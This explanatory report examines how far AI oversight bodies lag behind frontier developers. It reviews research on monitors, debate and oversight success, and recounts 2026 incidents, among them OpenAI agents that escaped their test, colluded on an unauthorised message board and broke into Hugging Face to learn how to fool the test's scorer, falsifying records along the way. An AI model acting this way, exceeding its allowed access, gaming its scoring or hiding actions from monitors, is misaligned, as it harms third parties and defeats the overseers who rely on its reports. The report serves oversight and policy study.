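The table gives estimated success rates when the overseer starts 400 points below its target in general ability. The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer for the next stage. They use the number of stages that gives the highest success rate, and the oversight succeeds only if every stage does.

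| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate only looks like an exception because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

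These figures are projections from the fitted lines, and the games are simple. The models were role-playing, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding the ones that did. There is also no established way to convert Chatbot Arena ratings into points on Epoch AI's index, so these results don't give the success rate for an agency four months behind.

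An experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to that agency's position. A stronger model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In one version, the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its solution. In the other, the stronger model also acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

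| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2, not significant |

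Opus 4.5 came out ten weeks before Opus 4.6 and scores 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index. It solved 29% of these puzzles, compared with 61% for Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.5 became a much better judge when a critic helped it.

The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. The size of the gap did not decide whether it helped. The smaller gpt-oss model often repeated the critic's points without checking them. A review of its correct verdicts found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

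The useful critic was the stronger model, which an oversight body may not have. If the developer supplied it, the body would be relying on the developer's model to find fault with the developer's own work. The experiment covered only five pairs of models and used problems with definite answers, so it is weak evidence about messier questions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* finds no documented case of a frontier developer using methods of this kind in production.

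### Reading agent logs

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested how well models can spot misbehaviour in another model's logs. Agents worked on a software task while trying to complete a hidden task without attracting attention. Other models acted as monitors and rated how suspicious each log was. METR set the threshold for flagging a log so that a monitor would wrongly flag 5% of innocent runs. The share of hidden tasks caught rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's.

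When the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the agents' success depended on the ratio between the two models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. If this relationship holds generally, a fixed lag does not become more harmful while the pace of progress stays steady. If time horizons double every five months, a three-month lag always leaves the agent with a time horizon about 1.5 times the monitor's. If progress becomes three times as fast, the ratio rises to about 3.5. The relationship is tentative because METR used only six main tasks and nine hidden ones.

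More access to a model's reasoning can partly make up for a weaker tool. Monitors caught GPT-5 in an average of 52% of cases from its actions alone and in 80% when they could also read its reasoning, according to figures that METR corrected in July. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, where METR had only summaries of the reasoning, the rate rose from 72% to 78%. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that models are generally easier to monitor when they write out more of their reasoning. An agency with an older model and full reasoning logs may therefore do better than one with a newer model but no such logs.

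A stronger monitor is also better at telling cheating from ordinary mistakes. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave several monitors the same 60 logs of a small agent that could raise its score by cheating. The logs included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught only four of the attempts. With another, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the honest failures as cheating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine and raised one false alarm. For an investigator with thousands of logs, false alarms on more than half of the honest failures would make the small model nearly useless.

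A program with two rules did better than any of them, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm, because Kezendirane knew in advance which kinds of cheating to look for. When the cheating took a form that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of the 30 cases. The small model flagged many of them, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

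*The Oversight Gap (2026)* tested nine language models on whether they noticed when a value was of the wrong type for its field. They averaged 61% even when a 20-line program could have got every case right. More capable models did no better, as far as a sample of nine could show, but the models scored almost 100% once told what to compare. In a case like this, an agency would gain more from knowing what to look for than from a newer model.

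Turning a question into simple checks can let a small model oversee a much larger one. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each task into small facts, and a logic program to work out whether the facts break any rule. For example, if an agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, the program flags the mismatch. As the agents grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the accuracy of ordinary AI judges at detecting deception fell from 78–85% to 62–71%. With the formal checks, accuracy stayed at 91–96%, and even a judge with 7 billion parameters exceeded 90%.

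The benchmark's correct answers came from a vote among three frontier models, so these figures measure agreement with stronger AI. The method was also less accurate on complicated everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, where it scored between 64% and 82%. Most of its remaining errors came from the language model, which misread the instructions or the logs before the logic program ran.

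The best recent models can be almost perfect at a well-defined search. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so every time it answered, but it refused 741 of the conversations. Even an agency with the strongest tool could have 29% of its material left unsearched unless the developer relaxed the model's safeguards.

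UK AISI has its own AI monitor to detect when models cheat on its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, checked it against examples that people had found, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Any agency with an imperfect tool could do the same to learn roughly how much the tool misses, though only for kinds of cheating it already has examples of.

### When an older tool is good enough

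Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Elasky and colleagues found this in all five of their pairs. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems themselves but scored 76–91% when judging finished solutions. An overseer can therefore be somewhat behind the developer and still catch many of its mistakes.

It can also ask the developer for claims that are easy to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* proposes a procedure in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is 20% and the checks are independent, a false claim passes all five of them with a probability of:

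0.2^5 = 0.00032

That is about one in 3,000, however persuasive the model is. But the calculation fails if the checks share a weakness, such as relying on the same faulty experiment.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* warns about this kind of shared error. It also points out that parts of a large question remain matters of judgement. For example, an assessor may have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Experts may disagree about the answer, and a newer AI tool would not necessarily settle the disagreement.

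How much a lag hampers an overseer therefore depends on which of a developer's technical claims it is checking. A competent reader does not need a frontier model to see the flaws in the staff survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February risk report. A claim that a large body of AI-written code contains no sabotage is much harder to check. *Comprehension Audits* found no research on how people could review AI output on that scale, so an overseer would need AI to do most of the reading, and a weak model would be a greater handicap.

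Authority matters more than tools when an agency has to decide whether to stop a release. An agency with the legal power to demand evidence can make the developer show that a model is safe, and can refuse to allow the release if the evidence is poor. Without legal power, it can only publish its opinion, even if it has the best model available.

In June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models without much checking. It didn't need better AI to impose them. A test with older models such as GPT-5.5, like the one Anthropic ran afterwards, would have given officials a better idea of how much danger Fable 5 added, and that comparison did not require the newest tool.

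Staff may also understand an older model better because they have had time to learn which errors it makes, and each replacement means repeating tests like those UK AISI did on its monitor. Researchers sometimes choose a weaker model as a monitor because they trust it more. If an agency used a developer's newest model to investigate that same model, the tool could share the fault it was supposed to find. This is a good reason to keep an older model as a second check, but a weak reason to have only an older model, since METR's monitors missed more as the agents became more capable.

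### When a lag is costly

Attackers and defenders race to find software flaws, and even a small difference in ability can matter because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose the best model can find 100 serious flaws in a network and last season's model can find 90 of them. If the defender uses the older model and fixes everything it finds, an attacker with the newer one can still exploit the other ten.

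How much a weaker model hurts an agency's defense against attackers depends on the attackers' models, which may also be behind the frontier. Early access to new models therefore helps an agency against criminals who have to wait for the public release. An agency that has only open-weight models has no such advantage, because anyone can download the same ones.

Agencies can partly compensate by running an older model for longer or hiring people to look for flaws. Many also know of more flaws than they can fix, and a stronger tool would only lengthen the list. Faster patching would help them more than a newer model, at least until they had cleared the backlog.

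The main argument against tolerating a lag is that it would matter more once AI speeds up AI research. Buck Shlegeris points out that two months would then contain far more progress than they do now, so being two months behind might make much of an outsider's research irrelevant. He also worries that the public might learn about important safety decisions only after it was too late to reverse them.

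Epoch AI's scores for public models did not show such an acceleration in the first half of 2026. The top score rose by 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, almost exactly the usual rate. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace is for October and covers progress inside one company, which a general index of public models could take some time to reflect.

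But the pace can change suddenly. Models without the new reasoning methods had been improving by 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the methods more than doubled that rate. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that some of the apparent jump in 2024 could come from how researchers measure ability. If the jump was real, the capability gap more than doubled for an agency whose lag stayed the same.

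Faster progress would hurt overseers most in reading logs and searching for software flaws, where their tool competes directly with a newer model. It would also weaken the case for taking longer over the other two tasks. An agency might need only an older model and good staff to check a developer's safety claims over three months, but by then the developer could have replaced the model those claims described.

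## What oversight bodies held when the warnings of 2026 came

Three incidents in 2026 show what oversight bodies had to work with when a frontier model did something alarming. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. Some agencies knew about the danger from Mythos Preview for weeks before they could use the model. In the two OpenAI cases, the outsiders who needed to act did not know at first that an AI model was responsible, and a stronger tool could not have made up for all of that delay.

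### Mythos Preview from February to June

Anthropic staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card. Anthropic had assessed the model's alignment beforehand, in a new kind of review that lasted 24 hours. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, while it was monitoring internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic called the final model greatly improved. An outsider who tested only the final version could therefore have missed most of what the company had seen.

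Anthropic updated its safety policy on the same day. The policy requires Anthropic's company-wide risk reports to cover an internal model if the company decides that the model could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. The first such report came out at about the same time and apparently did not mention Mythos Preview. Staff had just begun to use the model, so Anthropic may not yet have known how capable it was. But the reports come three to six months apart, so the next regular one was not due until late May at the earliest.

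Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Officials could have read about it in late March, when Fortune reported the leak, and Anthropic may have told some of them privately before that. An agency that relied on public information would have learned of the model between one month and six weeks after Anthropic started using it.

IFP describes the government's first response as hasty. Within days of the announcement, the White House set up a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Neither step required access to the model. A bank can install overdue patches once it knows that attackers will soon have better tools, but it needs Mythos Preview or a model nearly as good to find out which of its systems Mythos Preview could break into.

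The government bodies that might have helped were in very different positions that month:

| Body | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Was testing the model's hacking ability, according to a news report |
| NSA | Was using the model, according to two unnamed sources |
| CISA | Had a briefing from Anthropic but no model |
| UK AISI | Could test the model only with Anthropic's consent |
| EU AI Office | Could ask for the model but could not yet penalise a refusal |

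CISA's lag is unusually easy to measure. The agency received Mythos Preview around 10 June, 64 days after the announcement and 106 days after Anthropic's staff did. A week later it still had no clear White House guidance, so its lag for working use was at least 113 days. Anthropic had released the model's successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, about a day before CISA received Mythos Preview.

The harm caused by the wait is hard to estimate. Anthropic's partners were already using the model to find flaws in widely used software, and their fixes would have protected many of the systems that CISA worries about. But CISA could not use the model to search federal networks or to check what Anthropic had said in the briefing. It was also advising infrastructure operators about a danger it knew of only second-hand.

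In Europe, the Commission could not use the EU AI Office's enforcement powers until 2 August, 117 days after the announcement. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack surprised OpenAI, but its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

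| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test but decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
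| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker has broken in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered. If an outside body had heard about the 5 July discovery that day, it would have had six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not have done any better than OpenAI, whose own responders had most of the facts, and an American agency would probably have had no legal power to stop the tests.

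OpenAI also had the strongest models of anyone involved, yet it took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI writes that the automated checks it uses in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. The company therefore missed the attack for lack of monitoring, and a regulator with the newest model could just as easily fail to monitor.

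### What officials and defenders had in July

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, and reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters, which heard from people familiar with the investigation that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after somebody had notified the FBI. The FBI may therefore have known about the attack for several days without knowing that AI agents in OpenAI's own tests had carried it out.

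It is less clear when other agencies learned who was responsible. The White House was monitoring the incident after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Two days after the disclosure, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had informed the White House or the cybersecurity agencies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account of that statement gives no dates.

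CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 before its public release on 9 July, so the government knew something about the model behind roughly 5% of the attacking agents. It probably knew little about the research model behind the rest. Only a few OpenAI staff used that model, and the company never planned to release it, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped running it.

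Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish studying an attack from planning one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, reports that the responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. The filters had made a weaker model more useful to them than the best ones. A government agency with only an ordinary customer account could have run into the same filters.

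### What METR established in six days

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the disclosure. The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but they went back twice because their data was incomplete. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

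The terms limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the signs of trouble in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

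Within those limits, METR learned a good deal:

- About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group.
- Many agents had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. The creators of the test estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets.
- The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive.
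- Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in quickly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.
- Around 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, in small experiments. The reasoning that METR saw about altering records concerned the scorer, not people.

The finding about motive changes what a developer should fix. OpenAI's first account, as KQED summarised it, was that the agents expected to find the test answers at Hugging Face. If that were their only motive, hiding the answers better would remove much of the temptation. METR's version suggests that agents with an impossible task may seek any information about how their work is scored.

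METR also checked whether OpenAI had left out important transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. An outsider can do this kind of check without access to the model if it has two sets of records to compare.

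The weakness of the AI tools was harder to overcome. GPT-5.6 Sol, often working as a hierarchy of agents and sub-agents, produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of it by hand and had to defer to Sol on much of the rest. Because Sol had also taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, though they saw no specific case of this.

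A reader's comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, quotes an example from METR's footnotes. One of the attacking agents had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the episode, its review suggested that the first write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Investigators who read only the summaries could have missed the deception.

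Other commenters asked why METR had not also used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model, which would have been less likely to share Sol's biases. METR's report does not say whether OpenAI ruled this out. This safeguard would have cost little compared with $400,000 of credits, but METR would have had to either send OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor or run a weaker model on site. OpenAI was developing GPT-6 Astra by then, so its staff may already have had a better tool for reading the same logs.

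Several commenters thought OpenAI's right to remove non-public information made the report less than independent. OpenAI did remove some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. Where they could not, a summary at the top of the report indicates whether OpenAI removed anything important. According to that summary, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. The narrow scope of METR's questions seems to have weakened the report more than the redactions did. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had agreed not to investigate the company's handling of the incident, so the public has only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew in May and June.

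### Why California law required no report

SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Two features of the law explain this. It mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face did neither. It also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation, as Goyal and colleagues note, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The exclusion exists because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests all the time, and having to report each case would discourage testing and flood the state with reports. But it makes little sense once the agents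 have left the test and broken into another company.

Even if the law had applied, it might not have produced faster notice. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If that period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI voluntarily told the public. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. That earlier deadline would have applied only if the state treated an attack on the developer's own systems as a reportable incident.

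Outsiders can't tell whether the confidential risk summaries that OpenAI must send to the same office covered the research model. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, thought it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

Afterwards, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records, but with little success by early September. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argues that an earlier bill of his, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Audits would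 have given someone outside the company a regular reason to look for problems, but a yearly audit could easily have missed those that developed between May and July.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of its breach much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

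An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government found no sign that the agent had reached personal information.

According to the messages, the breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. This probably explains why Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). An Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives 18 July, which looks like a mistake because OpenAI's *How we will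 do better for Australia* (2026) also places the incident in June.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It had therefore known about the incident for at least 29 days, and may have taken the other 54 to notice it.

The notice was an email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach. The government's failure to tell its own AI safety institute sooner was serious, though OpenAI had caused most of the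 delay.

Even then, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public two days later. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems, and set up a taskforce and a rapid review. It also promised an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had not detected the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

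Better AI tools might have helped Services Australia find the flaw in its portal before the breach. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not particularly high, and even an older model might well have found the flaw if someone had used it to look. After the agent broke in, a newer model would have helped only if staff had used it to search the portal's logs. Without a warning, they had no particular reason to search the logs of a website for public health statistics.

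### Where outside testing worked

Oversight had some success in the same months. For example, Transformer credits UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Finding vulnerabilities before a release is more useful, because the developer can fix them before attackers have the model.

UK AISI could find these weaknesses without a model stronger than the developer's because it had access in time and knew a good deal about how the safeguards worked. It also works with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, so its knowledge can reach people who defend networks.

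These tests, though, covered models being prepared for release, with the safeguards that customers would get. OpenAI had switched off the hacking filters on the GPT-5.6 agents that attacked Hugging Face, so even perfect filters would have made no difference. The main model in that attack and the one in the Australian case were internal and ran without the usual safeguards. UK AISI's success shows that testing before release can work, but such tests would not have prevented either incident.

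### Late notice and weak tools

Earlier notice and better tools would have helped in different cases. If CISA had received Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, its lag would have fallen from 106 days to 42. Australia's AI Safety Institute would still have waited 92 days to hear about the breach, even with OpenAI's newest model. METR needed both earlier notice and better tools. With access to the main model, it could have changed the agents' instructions to see whether they still attacked, and an investigation that began in early July might have come in time to prevent the attack.

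The intervals in the table start from different events, so they are not a ranking of the bodies.

| Case and body | Late notice | Missing or weak tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: CISA | Up to 42 days from first internal use to the announcement | 64 more days without the model, then at least a week without clear guidance on its use |
| Hugging Face: the public and any officials who relied on OpenAI's announcement | 24 days from the alert of 27 June, or 1 day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | No access to the main model before or after the attack |
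| Hugging Face: METR | 8 more days from the announcement to an agreement on terms | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, with errors that METR could only partly check, and no way to query the main model |
| Medicare portal: Services Australia | 83 days from the breach to OpenAI's email, and almost 36 hours until staff saw it | No detection of the breach, and 12 days from the email to the briefing that explained what the agent had done |
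| Medicare portal: Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 days from the breach, the last 9 of them within the Australian government | No access to the internal model, as far as the released messages show |

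## Proposals to give overseers the strongest models sooner

Most proposals for shortening the lag concern its early stages, when only the developer's staff have the model or officials are still requesting access. They would give overseers information about a model or a chance to test it. Fewer would help overseers use the model in their own work.

| Proposal | What an overseer would get | Part of the lag it would shorten |
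|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure of internal models | Information or access to the model, depending on the version | Internal-only use |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Nothing by itself, but time for testing if tests take place during the wait | None directly, though progress inside the company would slow |
| Faster public release | Working use of the public version, and black-box testing | Internal-only use and negotiation |
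| Research centres as assessors, and public criteria for trusted partners | Testing access for the centres, and possibly working use for partners | Negotiation and security clearance |
| Mandatory audits | Information, and probably some testing access | Internal-only use and negotiation, for the auditor |
| Standing contracts for emergencies | Working use | Negotiation and procurement |

### Disclosing internal models

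The America First Policy Institute wants companies to tell the government about their best models while only their own staff can use them. Under all three versions of its proposal, a company would have to notify the government as soon as a model matched or beat the company's best existing system on the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409, even if the model was still in development.

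In the mildest version, agencies would announce that the order's provision on models "under development" includes access to internal models. This needs no new law, but companies could still decline. In the toughest version, the President would require top companies to give their internal models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies at once. The institute does not name a law that would allow this, so companies could well challenge it in court. In the third version, companies would only report, perhaps monthly, on benchmark scores, known vulnerabilities and the computing power they devote to internal models. These reports could be voluntary or compulsory.

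If these rules had existed in February 2026, either of the first two could have given agencies Mythos Preview up to 42 days before its announcement. The third would have produced at least one monthly report during those 42 days. Officials could then have started asking for access in March instead of April, though the report alone would not have let CISA search its networks with the model.

The trigger has two weaknesses. Developers change internal models constantly, so a company might set off the trigger each time it saved an improved version, and a small agency could not test every version. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that was much better at AI research but slightly worse at hacking would not set off the trigger. The institute wants similar benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become capable enough.

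Monthly reports look like the best value of the three proposals. They cost little and show which models exist, which a regulator has to know before it can ask for one. But officials would still need access to some of the models to check the companies' figures.

### A wait before a new model builds the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test it, and embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.

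The new element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period. The aim is to stop AI from building its successors faster than people can follow.

The wait alone would not give outsiders the model, and the company's staff could still use the model for other work. The wait would mainly affect the capability gap, because the company would have to build its next model using an older one. But if the mandatory tests ran during the wait, testers would have about 43 to 64 weekdays, two to three times the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice calls appropriate for most cases.

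Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much this would slow AI development. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

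Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that the company also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lifland calculates that a 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept to it throughout. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Häggström considers 14 days wholly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

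A 14-day wait includes ten weekdays, half of what the Code recommends for testing. A 90-day wait could hold back a company's research. Mythos 5 was the newest model of its line for 84 days, and if models keep arriving at that pace, a company that waited 90 days would never use its newest model for research. If only one company waited, it would fall behind its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a law. An American law would still not bind Chinese developers, and Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take years of slowdown and an international agreement.

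Somebody would also have to check that the company was really waiting. Research on future models is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming, and only people inside the company could see which of the two a given task was. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could do the checking.

### The charge of regulatory capture

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by keeping out smaller rivals. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had already opposed a system of approvals in September, when he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

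The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a competitor with neither. Large companies can also absorb the cost of audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a power to block training is close to a licensing requirement, and existing companies often benefit from licensing.

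But the waiting period would mostly restrict companies already at the frontier, since a small company catching up would seldom have a model with significantly greater capabilities. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules, a position that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports. That liability would make the law a poor way for Amodei to protect his own company.

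Sacks's alternative would do little for overseers, because a court case over a harmful product begins after the harm and doesn't give agencies a model to test beforehand. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that liability might make companies release models more slowly without restraining internal use, which would widen the gap.

Exempting small developers would answer part of Sacks's criticism. Letting an agency that can test models itself set the thresholds would also answer part of it, because an agency that relied on the companies' own results would be easy to capture.

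### Faster public release

If a company released each new model soon after training it, overseers would not need special permission to use it, and foreign bodies such as UK AISI would not have to wait for a place on an American list. An agency with an approved product could get the model almost at once, as federal customers got GPT-5.6 the day after its release. The agency would still have to pay for the model and train its staff.

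The AI Futures essay warns about the widening gap, but its main concern is that a company will use a model with harmful goals to build the next one, and that the successor will inherit those goals. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may have made the decisive mistake months earlier. Holding back the release would then do little good, and fewer outsiders would have had the chance to notice the problem or study similar models. The group's scenario *AI 2027* describes how this could go wrong, with only the leading company and a few senior officials seeing how fast AI is improving while the public has versions that are months old.

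The essay also takes the case for delay seriously. It thinks that:

- over weeks or months, holding a model back probably reduces misuse;
- over one to five years the effect is unclear, because release also shows people what the dangers are and lets more defenders prepare;
- in the longer term, delay is probably harmful, because society would be less ready for much stronger systems.

The balance also depends on the kind of danger. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a company can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much, whereas refusing to discuss software flaws seriously hinders the people trying to fix them.

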